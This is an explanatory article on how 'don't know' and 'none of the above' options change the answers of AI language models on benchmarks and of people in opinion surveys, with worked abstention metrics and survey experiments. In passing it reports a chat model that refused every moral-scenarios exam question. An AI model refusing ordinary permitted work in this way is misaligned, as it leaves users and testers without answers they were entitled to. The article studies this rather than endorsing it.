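# Offering AI systems an opt-out in structured tasks: how "don't know" and "none of these" options change their answers

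## What an opt-out option is and how its effects are counted

An opt-out option is a reply to a closed question, such as "I don't know" or "none of the above", that selects none of the substantive answers. Survey researchers have long asked whether such replies remove guesses or let people avoid thinking. The same question now applies to AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people give them many tasks that allow only certain replies. One quiz question, printed in three forms, shows what can vary.

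Which city is the capital of Australia?

- Forced choice: (A) Sydney, (B) Melbourne, (C) Canberra, (D) Perth.
- With a don't-know option: the same four cities, and (E) I don't know.
- With a none-of-the-above option: the same four cities, and (E) None of the above.

Under forced choice, someone who doesn't know the answer has to guess. An "I don't know" option lets them say so. If the added option is "None of the above" instead, they can avoid naming a city only by claiming that all four are wrong, which is also a guess, and a bad one in this example.

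The quiz is a structured task, meaning one in which the reply must come from a fixed set or fit a fixed form. Sorting a complaint into one of six categories is another, and so is filling in the date field on a form. Tool choice also belongs here: a model reads a request and picks the outside program, a weather service for instance, that should handle it. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied small models that had ten tools to choose from, and drew a useful distinction. A required file format restricts how a model may write its answer, whereas a fixed list of tool names restricts which answers exist. If software confines the output to those ten names and nobody has added "None", the model cannot abstain, however unsuitable the tools are. (To abstain is to take an opt-out, in whatever words the designer offers it.)

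### What each kind of opt-out claims

Opt-outs look interchangeable, and test designers often treat them that way. But each kind carries a different claim.

| Kind | Typical wording | What the answerer claims by choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't-know | "I don't know" | I lack the knowledge or the opinion |
| Cannot-be-determined | "Not enough information" | The information given does not settle the question |
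| None-of-the-above | "None of the above" | No listed answer is right |
| Decline | "Refused" | I am unwilling to answer, whatever I know |

Any of these opt-out options can be true while another is false. If the quiz lists Brisbane instead of Canberra, someone who knows Australia's capital can truthfully choose "None of the above" but not "I don't know". If Canberra is listed, "None of the above" is false for everyone, but someone who never learned the capital can still truthfully choose "I don't know".

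A "cannot be determined" option suits questions that leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that test whether models hold back when they should, describes a dog owner with a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but leaves out the dog's weight. Suppose the choices were 25, 50 and 100 milligrams. Even a vet with perfect knowledge of the drug could not pick one, since those doses would be right for dogs of 5, 10 and 20 kilograms respectively. "None of the above" could easily be false. "I don't know" would be true but unhelpful, because it suggests that the vet lacks knowledge, and the owner might look for another vet instead of weighing the dog.

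Declining is different again, because it makes no claim about what the model knows. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that Llama2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from 2023, refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Each question lists a right answer, but a tester can't tell from the refusals whether the model could have found it.

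The published schemes for sorting abstentions do not quite match these four kinds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Its scheme is meant for open conversation with chatbots, where there is no list of answers, so "none of the above" has no obvious place in it. Kirichenko and colleagues name six situations that call for abstaining, and only one, out-of-date training data, is clearly about the model. In the other five, nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the background lacks a key detail, or the asker's intent is unclear.

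Some cases are borderline. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) classify "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" as ambiguous, since more than one film has that title. They classify a question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, as exceeding the model's knowledge. One could also call this a defect in the question, since more knowledge would not reveal an author.

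Many tests combine "don't know" and "none of these" into a single option. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of 2,900 multiple-choice questions in which the only opt-out is "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half of the questions, a plausible wrong answer replaces the right one. A model that opts out on these gets the same credit whether it has ruled out every listed answer or has no idea. On the other half, opting out may be an honest admission of ignorance or a false claim that the right answer is missing, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

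*BBQ* (2021), a test of social bias, pools its opt-outs in a similar way. Its questions follow short stories about two people, and only some of the stories give enough information to answer. An item reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) asks who was hearing impaired and offers the grandson, the 72-year-old and "Not enough information". Other items word the third choice differently. *DeCAP* (2025) lists ten of these other wordings, including "Not known", "Can't answer" and "Cannot be determined", and BBQ counts them all as a single category, UNKNOWN. The test's designers varied the wording because models can react to changes that mean little to people.

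The same abstention word can mean different things under different instructions. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) includes one prompt that tells the model to answer ABSTAIN if it is unsure, and another that tells it to answer ABSTAIN if none of the choices is correct. A model that is unsure but suspects the right answer is listed should abstain only under the first instruction.

A small comparison in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test in which several answers can be right at once, suggests that the distinction between "I don't know" and "None of the above" matters modestly in practice. The model chooses an opt-out to stop selecting answers. With "I don't know" as the opt-out, three small models picked too many answers more often than with "None of the above", and their share of fully correct replies was one to two percentage points lower. Research reviewed in *Abstention Is Not Threshold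 Compliance* (2026) gives a broader reason for care, since the way testers offered abstention could affect it more than the stakes did.

### Counting the outcomes

When only some questions in a set list a right answer, there are five possible outcomes, which Wen and colleagues set out in a table. In an invented example, a model takes a 100-question test twice, once under forced choice and once with an opt-out. A right answer is listed for 80 of the questions but not for the other 20.

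| Outcome | Right answer listed? | What the model does | Forced choice | With opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes | Picks it | 60 | 54 |
| Wrong answer | Yes | Picks another answer | 20 | 8 |
| False abstention | Yes | Abstains | 0 | 18 |
| False answer | No | Picks an answer anyway | 20 | 6 |
| Correct abstention | No | Abstains | 0 | 14 |

Accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 54%, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank the model lower for having the option. Wrong and false answers together fall much further, from 40 to 14.

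Coverage is the share of questions that receive a substantive answer, here 68%, and the abstention rate is the remaining 32%. Accuracy among answered questions is 54 out of 68, or 79%, up from 60% under forced choice. Whether it is worth losing six correct answers to avoid 26 errors depends on how bad an error is compared with a lost correct answer. The same comparison sets the threshold, the chance of being right below which abstaining is better than answering.

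If the model otherwise kept to the choices it made under forced choice, six of the 18 false abstentions replaced correct answers and twelve replaced wrong ones. In those twelve cases, "I don't know" would have been a fair description of the model's knowledge, and the abstention counts as false only because one of the listed options was correct. "None of the above" would have been untrue in all 18 cases. The same count can therefore come from a reasonably honest model or a badly mistaken one, depending on which opt-out the tester offered.

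Any single figure can mislead on its own. A model that answered only the easiest 1% of questions could reach 100% accuracy on those it answered. Lee describes the opposite problem with tools: a model that replies "None" to everything gets a perfect score on the requests that no tool fits, so he always reports accuracy on the other requests too. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of weighing errors against coverage to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, and to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener that made the trade-off explicit.

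Papers use the term "abstention rate" for different measures. Wen and colleagues compute it over all questions, which gives 32% in the example. Itai and colleagues compute it over only the questions that call for abstention, which gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, and a higher rate is better. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, mostly report it over questions that have an answer, which gives 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, and a higher rate is worse.

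"Abstention recall" also depends on how it is defined. It is 70% by Kirichenko and colleagues' method but 50% by the formula in Wen and colleagues' survey, which also counts the eight wrong answers as cases where the model should have abstained. Even "accuracy" can be 54%, 79% or, if correct abstentions count as successes, 68%.

A cleaner practice is to report the two kinds of mistake separately, each as a share of the questions where it can occur. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, using a false-answer rate (6 out of 20 in the example, or 30%) and a false-abstention rate (18 out of 80, or 22.5%). They deleted the right answers to some questions about long articles and gave the questions to eleven models in several formats. In one format, five questions shared a pooled list of options, and an instruction allowed the models to answer "none".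 In another, each question had its own short list, which included "none of these".

All eleven models gave fewer false answers with the printed option, but ten made more false abstentions. Qwen3-32B, for example, answered 99% of the unanswerable questions in the pooled format and 52% with the printed option, while its false abstentions rose from zero to 11%. The printed option explains only part of the drop in false answers, since the same model answered 78% with short lists and only the instruction. Eltahir and colleagues conclude that an abstention rate means little unless the reader knows which format produced it, which seems right.

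### How a language model picks an option

A language model reads its prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each of the model's several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the string, drawing on earlier positions but not later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). The model uses the last layer's state at the last position to assign a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, an opt-out adds one more option letter that can take probability from the others.

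Testers can turn those probabilities into an answer in several ways. They can let the model write freely and read the text. They can block every token outside the permitted set, as Lee did with tool names. Or they can pick the letter with the highest probability without having the model write anything, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) did with MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*.

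Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters always yields a choice, even when the model was about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model had to pick one of five numbers as a forecast. The model put nearly all its probability on the letter "A", in reply to a quiz question quoted earlier in the prompt. The five numbers together had about five trillionths of the probability, but the scoring method still returned a forecast.

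A tester who compares only the probabilities of the letters A to D will record a substantive answer even when the model would have written "I don't know". Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and found that the most likely letter disagreed with the written answer on 51% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% for the largest model in the same family.

Instruction tuning is the training that turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate example dialogues, then usually train it on which of two replies people prefer. More recently, they have added training on problems with checkable answers. Some papers use the term for the whole sequence, others only for the imitation stage.

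This training can change how a model answers without adding much to what it has learned. Laubrock tested whether models could judge if statements, including negated ones, were true. Simple classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly using any of the models' internal states, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until later training corrected the problem. A model's "I don't know" is therefore hard to check, because the model may have the information without using it in its reply.

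Tuning also affects how reliable a model's probabilities are. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Across six open models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13.1. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which also compares base models with their tuned versions, reports higher confidence after tuning but no uniform change in calibration, so tuning probably doesn't worsen calibration in every model.

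Ling and colleagues suspect that tuning has another side effect. In the training examples, a model gives the same reply and earns the same reward whether it abstains because a question has no answer or because the question is too hard. Tuning would then teach models when abstaining looks appropriate, but not which of these two claims they are making. Ling and colleagues inferred this from comparisons of existing models and did not train one to test it.

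## How people respond when a survey offers "no opinion"

Survey researchers can't directly see whether an answer reflects a real opinion, but they can ask the same person the same question again years later. The American political scientist Philip Converse used interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960 in which the same people gave their views on government policy. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reports that their answers were unstable, with a correlation typically between 0.3 and 0.5 for answers two years apart, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

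Converse doubted that people's answers changed mainly because they had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so changes of mind in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although people had had twice as long to change their minds. He proposed that some people had fixed opinions, while the rest had no opinion and picked an answer at random. He called the random answers non-attitudes.

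An invented example shows how Converse could test this with a third interview. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, 400 from a fixed opinion and 600 by guessing. At the second interview, about 300 of the guessers switch sides and the other 300 repeat their answer by chance, so 700 people appear steady but only 400 of them have an opinion. At the third interview, the switchers' answers should be unrelated to their previous ones, and the correlation among the 700 should be about 400/700, or 0.57. The model's predictions were almost perfect on one real question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. On others, they were close enough for Converse to give real changes of mind a minor role. In the most extreme case, his interpretation implied that up to 80% of people had no position.

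Converse thought people invented answers to hide their ignorance, to please the interviewer, or because they felt obliged to say something. Critics who reanalysed the same interviews, including Christopher Achen and Robert Erikson, blamed the questions, because someone with a steady view can answer a vague question differently each time. Smith thought Converse's two groups were too neat and that attitudes shade into non-attitudes.

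The interviews already included an opt-out. In 1956 the interviewers said they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion on everything, then asked, "would you say you have an opinion on this or not?" If Converse was right, many people didn't take the opt-out and guessed instead.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested directly for invented answers, which repeated interviews can't identify individually. They asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and 33% took a side. Separately, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, which were real but extremely obscure, and 26% to 31% offered opinions.

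Sturgis and Smith (2010) report in *Fictitious issues revisited* that, in both projects, the share of people who gave an opinion on an imaginary law fell to around one in ten when the interviewer first explicitly offered them the chance to say they had no opinion. Any opinion on such a law was a false answer. The opt-out removed roughly two-thirds of these answers, and the remaining people gave one even though they had just heard that they could decline.

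According to Smith, many people seem to have supported the Monetary Control Act because they favored efforts to curb inflation and the act sounded like one. It actually dealt with bank regulation. Others chose blindly to avoid admitting ignorance, and a few may have confused the act with a real one they had heard of.

Sturgis and Smith found similar signs of reasoning when they asked people in Britain in 2006 about two invented bills, the Monetary Control Bill and the Agricultural Trade Bill. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the trade bill, perhaps because they thought it concerned aid and debt in poor countries, then a prominent issue. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to offer an opinion on either bill. Those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to offer one, though this result was clear only for the trade bill.

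Only 15% of the British respondents took a side on one bill and 11% on the other, far fewer than in the American experiments without a filter (wording that invites people without an opinion to say so). The British question had no "don't know" option, but it offered "neither support nor oppose", which between a fifth and a quarter of people chose. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many used this middle answer to register uncertainty without admitting ignorance. If so, a question can contain an opt-out its designer did not intend. Foddy's textbook chapter *Filters* (1993) counts "neutral" and "it depends" as filters.

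Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, repeated the test with three invented issues. They attributed the answers largely to pressure created by how the questions were asked and how interviewers handled "don't know" replies.

### Adding the option to the list or asking first

Schuman and Presser also studied filters on ordinary political questions. The three basic forms are easy to see with a statement that other researchers later used, "The Russians are basically trying to get along with America":

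- Standard form: Do you agree or disagree?
- Quasi-filter: Do you agree or disagree, or do you have no opinion on this?
- Full filter: Do you have an opinion on this? (If yes: Do you agree or disagree?)

People can still answer "don't know" to the standard form, but they have to volunteer it, and few do. Smith reports that explicitly offering the option typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points in Schuman and Presser's experiments. The rise was slightly smaller, about 18 points, in a 1978 test in the General Social Survey, a large American survey. When interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know if the question did not mention that reply, compared with 22.4% if it did. Hippler and Schwarz (1988) report in *"No Opinion"-Filters* that quasi-filters generally produce smaller increases than full filters.

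Offering a "no opinion" option increases abstention much more on some questions than on others. *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* (Krosnick, 2002) describes an experiment in which Howard Ehrlich gave students 29 questions about stereotypes of national and ethnic groups. Nobody abstained when the form had no opt-out. When it included "no opinion" and "can't decide", an average of 22% abstained, with a range of 5% to 57% across questions. Bishop and colleagues found that no-opinion filters attracted the most people on questions where many had already volunteered "no opinion" without a filter.

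A large rise in abstentions does not always change the balance of opinion. Suppose 45% of people agree with a statement, 45% disagree and 10% volunteer "don't know". A filter then leads another 20% to abstain. If they come equally from both sides, the split stays even, at 35% each. If 15 points come from those who would have agreed and 5 from those who would have disagreed, 30% agree and 40% disagree, so about 57% of those who answer are against the statement.

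Schuman and Presser concluded that the second kind of result occurs but is not typical. They also looked at whether filters changed the relationship between people's answers to different questions. Krosnick reports that in more than 20 experiments, the relationship changed significantly only three times, becoming stronger twice and weaker once.

Krosnick's review finds that people who choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it tend to have less education and less personal interest in the issue, and that they would otherwise tend to give moderate answers. Losing those moderate answers need not favour either side, which may help explain why the split between opposing sides often stays the same.

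### What the wording of a filter suggests

Some full filters are more demanding than others. "Do you have an opinion on this?" is a weak filter, and "Have you thought enough about this issue to have an opinion on it?" is a strong one. Earlier experiments had shown that strong filters lead more people to abstain. The usual explanation for why filters work was that asking a question implies the listener can answer it, so saying "I don't know" feels like breaking a rule unless the question permits it. This didn't explain the difference, because any filter gives that permission, so a weak one should work as well as a strong one.

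Hippler and Schwarz suggested that a strong filter also discourages people from giving an opinion, because they may conclude that difficult questions are coming and that a general leaning isn't enough to answer them. To test this, they gave 320 students at the University of Illinois a questionnaire with controversial statements, such as the one about the Russians. One group only had to consider the statement, and the other three each saw a different filter. All four groups then said how many follow-up questions they expected, how hard these would be and how likely they were to know enough to answer.

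| Version | Follow-up questions expected | Expected difficulty | Expected knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.9 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Quasi-filter | 3.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Weak full filter | 4.8 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Strong full filter | 7.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

Higher numbers mean harder questions in the third column and more confidence in one's knowledge in the fourth. The strong filter stands out on every measure. The quasi-filter and the weak full filter differed reliably only in how many questions people expected. In a second experiment, with 104 business students in Mannheim and a question about the treatment of terminally ill patients, the strong filter led people to expect six follow-up questions rather than the four they expected after the weak one, and to expect harder questions.

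Unlike these two experiments, which measured expectations, a third measured how many people abstained. It was a telephone survey of 336 adults in Mannheim in 1986 that asked whether horror videos harm teenagers. On the standard form, 3% volunteered "don't know", while 7% said no to a weak filter and 25% to a strong one. The interviewers then asked everyone the actual question, including those who had just said no to a filter, and all of them answered it.

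Hippler and Schwarz took this as support for their theory, since people who had expected a hard series of questions could easily manage a single general one. But the strong filter question in this survey was whether people had "thought much about this issue". Someone can truthfully say no to that and still have an opinion, so part of the rise from 7% to 25% may be due to the different question. People in the telephone survey also weren't asked what they expected, so the link between expectations and abstentions is a plausible inference.

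Only 29% of the 35 people who had first abstained thought the videos "very harmful", compared with 56% of those who had claimed an opinion. Hippler and Schwarz wondered if people were using the filter to avoid defending an unpopular view. They tested this in 1987 by asking 165 adults near Heidelberg about the sale of leaded petrol, and about what they thought most people believed. One in ten said they had no opinion, but again all of them gave one when asked directly. They placed their own view very close to the majority's, while people who had claimed an opinion placed theirs further away. This result contradicted the idea that abstainers were hiding unpopular views, although it rests on fewer than 20 of them. It fits better with the possibility that people who are unsure fall back on what they think most others believe.

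People with views on a subject may abstain because they are torn, not only because they expect hard questions. The 1956 election survey that Converse used distinguished ambivalence from having no opinion, because its answer card included "not sure, it depends". Smith calculated that 60.5% of the replies that took no side came from people who said they had no opinion and 34.2% from people who were ambivalent, while 5.4% were unclear. In 1960 the ambivalent share was 40.8%.

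The ambivalent share was even higher in other surveys Smith reviews, at 45% in a national survey on wind energy and about 80% among American students who could choose between the two kinds of reply. A single "don't know" box combines these groups, even though an ambivalent person may have thought about the issue more than most people who answered.

### Where the option appears in a web survey

Most of these experiments used interviewers or paper. In a web survey, the designer can decide how visible to make the opt-out on the screen. *Public opinion without opinions* (van de Maat, 2019) reports an experiment in which 29,333 members of a Dutch news programme's online panel answered 17 questions in the autumn of 2011. Each person saw one of seven versions. Six combined a strong filter, a weak filter or no filter with one of two ways to avoid the question itself. People could either choose a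 listed "don't know" or skip the question, though the list of answers did not mention skipping. The seventh version required everyone to answer.

| Average share giving no opinion | "Don't know" listed | Skipping possible but not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 11% | 7% |
| Weak filter | 9% | 6% |
| No filter | 8% | 1% |

When there was no filter, listing "don't know" raised abstentions from 1% to 8%, although people in both groups were free not to answer. On a question about how to handle pension fund shortfalls, abstentions rose from about 6% to 30%.

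These averages are all well below the roughly 20 points expected from earlier research. The panel may be part of the reason, since people who volunteer to answer a news programme's polls probably have more opinions than most.

The filter questions by themselves drew fewer abstentions, 5% to 6%, than a "don't know" in the list. Van de Maat had expected the reverse, because a separate question about whether someone has an opinion is hard to miss. The pension question suggests one explanation. Only about 6% said no to the strong filter on that topic, but the total who abstained rose to 32% after people saw the listed solutions and a "don't know" option. About a quarter of the group therefore said they had heard or read enough to have an opinion, then declined to pick a solution. A filter that comes before the solutions can't identify people who abstain after reading them. Some of these people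 may have realised that they knew less than they thought. Others may have had a view that matched none of the solutions and used "don't know" to mean "none of these".

The strong and weak filters differed by only about one percentage point on average, which seems to contradict Hippler and Schwarz, but the gap was much larger on the first two questions. On the first, about income differences, 17% to 19% of respondents abstained with the strong filter and 8% with the weak one. The gap was almost as large on the second, about welfare benefits, and mostly disappeared after that. On a later question, about whether the future queen's father should attend the coronation, slightly more people abstained with the weak filter.

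Van de Maat suggests that people may have worked out how the format operated. That would fit Hippler and Schwarz's theory well, because after two rounds people would have known that saying yes led to a short question or two, not a long test. But in surveys where a yes brings many follow-up questions, experienced panel members sometimes learn to say no to finish sooner. This is a form of satisficing (giving an acceptable answer while skipping the mental work that an accurate one needs).

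The balance of opinion among those who answered changed little, as Schuman and Presser would have predicted. On every question with two possible answers, the same side had a majority in all seven versions. For example, the share who opposed leaving the euro and returning to the guilder ranged from 72% to 80% across the versions. Van de Maat treats differences of this size as minor. They are minor for a question this lopsided, but on an issue that divided people almost evenly, a shift of eight points could change which side appeared to have a majority.

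## Whether the option removes guesses or lets people avoid thinking

The number of people who choose a "no opinion" option doesn't show whether it removed guesses or real opinions. If 20% of people choose it, some of them would otherwise have guessed, and losing their answers improves the data. Others may have had an opinion, or could have formed one with a little thought, but chose the option to avoid the effort. Researchers who think the option mainly removes non-attitudes (answers from people with no real opinion) tend to recommend it, while those who think it mainly invites satisficing (settling for an easy answer instead of thinking the question through) would leave it out.

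We can tell these accounts apart by asking people the same question twice. Suppose 800 people have fixed opinions on a yes-or-no question, evenly divided, and another 200 guess. If everyone answers twice, a year apart, the correlation between the two sets of answers will be about 0.8, since the guesses are unrelated from one year to the next. Now suppose the survey offers an opt-out and 200 people take it. If they are the 200 guessers, the correlation among the rest rises to 1. If they come from both groups in proportion to their sizes, 640 people with opinions and 160 guessers remain, so the correlation is still about 0.8 and the survey has lost 160 real opinions.

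| What researchers can check | If the option removes non-attitudes | If the option invites satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency when people answer again later | Higher with the option | No higher |
| Relationships with answers to other questions | Stronger with the option | No stronger |
| Forced answers from people who would have abstained | Close to random | Meaningful |
| Who abstains | People who know or care little about the subject | People who find the question hard or don't want to make the effort |

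The last row hardly separates the accounts, because the two descriptions often fit the same people.

### Krosnick's theory of satisficing

Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in 1956, and Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought it into survey research in 1987. Krosnick developed it into a full theory of survey answers in 1991. *Satisficing in Surveys* (Roberts and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 141 studies that used the theory or tested similar ideas.

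Answering carefully takes four steps. A person who is asked whether the government should spend more on railways has to understand the question, recall what they know and feel about railways, form a judgement from this, and choose the listed answer closest to it. In weak satisficing, people go through all four steps carelessly. They might accept the first reasonable answer, or agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. In strong satisficing, they skip at least one step. They might say "don't know", support keeping things as they are, give every item in a list the same rating, or pick an answer at random.

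Krosnick proposed that satisficing depends on the difficulty of the task and on the person's ability and motivation:

p(satisficing) = (a₁ × difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. These quantities have no natural units, so the formula is best read as a claim about how they combine. If the weights and the difficulty all equal 1, raising motivation from 1 to 2 lowers the result from 1 to 0.5 for someone with an ability of 1, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 for someone with an ability of 2. Motivation should therefore matter most for people who find the task hard. Roberts and colleagues found 64 studies that examined more than one of the three factors, and half reported a significant interaction.

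The evidence on "don't know" answers fits satisficing theory fairly well. Of the 38 studies that examined them, 24 found at least one effect in the predicted direction and eight found at least one in the opposite direction. For giving every item the same rating, the corresponding numbers were 15 and 12. But many of these studies used education as their measure of ability. If less educated people say "don't know" more often, they may be avoiding effort or they may have fewer opinions. Roberts and colleagues also noticed that researchers who failed to find the predicted pattern usually concluded that their respondents weren't satisficing, not that the theory was wrong.

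The theory doesn't settle what happens when the option is removed. Saying "don't know" and picking at random are both forms of strong satisficing, so someone who doesn't want to think could switch to picking at random. Forced answers will be meaningful only if people have an opinion they can report with little effort, or if removing the option gets them to do some thinking.

### Whether the remaining answers are better

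*The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) is the most influential test of this question. It compared answers with and without a "no opinion" option in nine experiments from three household surveys, carried out in person and by telephone around 1990.

The option appealed most to people with the least education and to those who put little effort into answering. People also took it more often on questions that came later in a survey. Tiredness explains this much better than a lack of opinions does, because people don't lose their opinions during a long interview. People who answered secretly abstained more than those who answered aloud, but this result fits either explanation, since being lazy and admitting ignorance are both easier without an interviewer listening.

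Krosnick and colleagues then checked whether people gave consistent answers over time, and whether their answers responded to a deliberate change in the question. The second check works because guessers don't react to details. Suppose 70% of people with real opinions would support a plan costing $10 and 40% would support it at $100, a gap of 30 percentage points. If a fifth of the sample guesses, the gap shrinks to 24 points. An option that removed all the guessers would restore it to 30.

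Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not make the answers worse on either measure. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may not improve data and may prevent researchers from recording some meaningful opinions. This became the standard advice, and many survey organisations stopped offering the option. But the failure to find an improvement is weaker evidence than it may seem. In the invented example, the option improves the gap by only six points even when it works perfectly, and a survey needs a large sample to detect a difference of that size.

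Earlier studies had similar results. McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, ran experiments with no-opinion filters in two telephone surveys around Akron, Ohio. They measured reliability, meaning how far differences between people's answers reflect real differences between the people rather than noise. The filters did not improve reliability for questions about self-esteem, attitudes toward lawyers, or anomia (a feeling of being cut off from society), and may have reduced it for self-esteem. *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1991) compared 96 attitude questions from five surveys that each interviewed people three times. Questions with an explicit "don't know" option were no more reliable than the others.

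Self-esteem is a weak test of filters, though, because almost everyone has some view of their own worth, which leaves few non-attitudes to remove. The case for filters is strongest on subjects where many people can't have an opinion, such as the obscure laws that Schuman and Presser asked about.

Reliability can also be a misleading measure of quality. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures*, an experiment with students and members of a paid survey website, started from the prediction that satisficing would make answers look more reliable than they are. Someone who ticks "agree" for every item in a list without reading the items gives very consistent answers. Repeating the interview doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person who agrees with everything this year will probably do so again next year. If an opt-out removes some of these people, reliability could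 fall while the answers get better.

### What people say when they have to answer

A more direct approach is to ask the people who abstained to answer without the option. The experiments in Mannheim and Heidelberg did this on a small scale, and everyone who had claimed to have no opinion gave one when asked directly.

Gilljam and Granberg (1993), in *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?*, asked people three questions about nuclear power in the same interview. The first offered a "no opinion" option, which 15% chose. The two later questions did not offer it, and only 3% and 4% failed to answer them, so most of the people who had chosen "no opinion" answered both. Their two answers had a correlation of about 0.4, whereas random guesses would have been unrelated. Among people who had answered the first question, the correlation was about 0.8.

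Perhaps half the abstainers had opinions as firm as everyone else's and the other half guessed, which would make the correlation about half as strong, as it was. Or nearly all of them may have had weak opinions. Either way, the option removed some real information along with a lot of noise.

But related answers in one interview don't prove that someone had an opinion beforehand. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people don't have a settled attitude on most political issues, and answer from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. A person who has just seen a report about a nuclear accident might oppose nuclear power in both answers, then support it a month later after a large electricity bill. Their answers wouldn't be random, but they wouldn't reflect an existing opinion either. This also makes the effect of forced choice harder to predict, because guesses pull a result toward an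 even split, but ideas that come easily to mind could push it either way.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested the standard advice again with 4,810 people from an American online panel. Everyone got eight questions about current policies, including abortion, the minimum wage and the estate tax, each with two sides to choose from. A random half also saw "don't know" as the last option. The researchers told both groups before the survey that they could skip any question.

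The group without a printed "don't know" was allowed to skip questions but left only 10 of 19,240 unanswered (0.05%). The other group abstained 2,868 times out of 19,240 (15%). Van de Maat's Dutch experiment had found a similar but much smaller difference between an option people could see and one they had to know about. Permission to skip is a poor substitute for an option on the screen. One participant, who no longer had the "don't know" option when the survey returned to the estate tax, wrote to the researchers, "I had no idea at all what to answer on that one".

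The abstention rate was 38.5% on the estate tax and 20% on capital gains tax, compared with about 6% to 13% on the other issues. The option raised abstentions by more than 20 percentage points among people who answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly, and by about 10 points among those who answered four or five correctly.

People who answered despite having a "don't know" option were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered one. The difference averaged 0.2 standard deviations, ranging from 0.07 for the minimum wage to 0.6 for the estate tax, where average confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.39 on a four-point scale. Elkjær and Wlezien count this in favour of the non-attitude account, since satisficing theory makes no obvious prediction about confidence. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Krosnick's satisficing theory could also predict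 this result. People with half-formed opinions have to work harder to answer, so they might opt out, which would raise the average confidence of those who still answer.

When "don't know" was available, average support for the policies fell from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, and three policy positions lost their majorities, including repeal of the estate tax, where "don't know" became the most common answer. But among people who took a side, the balance barely changed. On average it moved one percentage point further from an even split, which could easily be chance. The largest shift, three points on Covid vaccine mandates, was the only one of the eight that was statistically significant.

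The changes were larger than these averages among the least informed 18% of people. For them, the option moved the balance by 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 on abortion and 5.6 on an infrastructure bill, always away from an even split. The shift was 5 points on transgender military service and 3 on the minimum wage, but these estimates were less certain. The best-informed people's answers hardly changed on any of these five issues. On the other three issues, the least informed didn't move in the direction we would expect if they had been guessing.

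Shifts of this size can distort comparisons between groups. On abortion and infrastructure, the option changed whether the best-informed or the least-informed group appeared more supportive. Since political knowledge is related to income and education, a survey without the option could exaggerate or hide a disagreement between rich and poor.

The estate tax result is the largest, and guessing alone doesn't fully explain it. When the option was available, 56% of the least informed people abstained, and 39% of those who answered wanted to keep the tax. If all the abstainers had guessed at random under forced choice, support for keeping it would have been about 45%, but it was close to 50%. The people who would have abstained may have leaned toward keeping the tax, as Zaller and Feldman's theory allows, although the group was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

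Elkjær and Wlezien also estimated that 37% of people who would have chosen "don't know" guessed when they didn't have that option. The share was 73% among the least informed and 4% among the best informed. By this estimate, the rest had a preference and would have used "don't know" to avoid reporting it.

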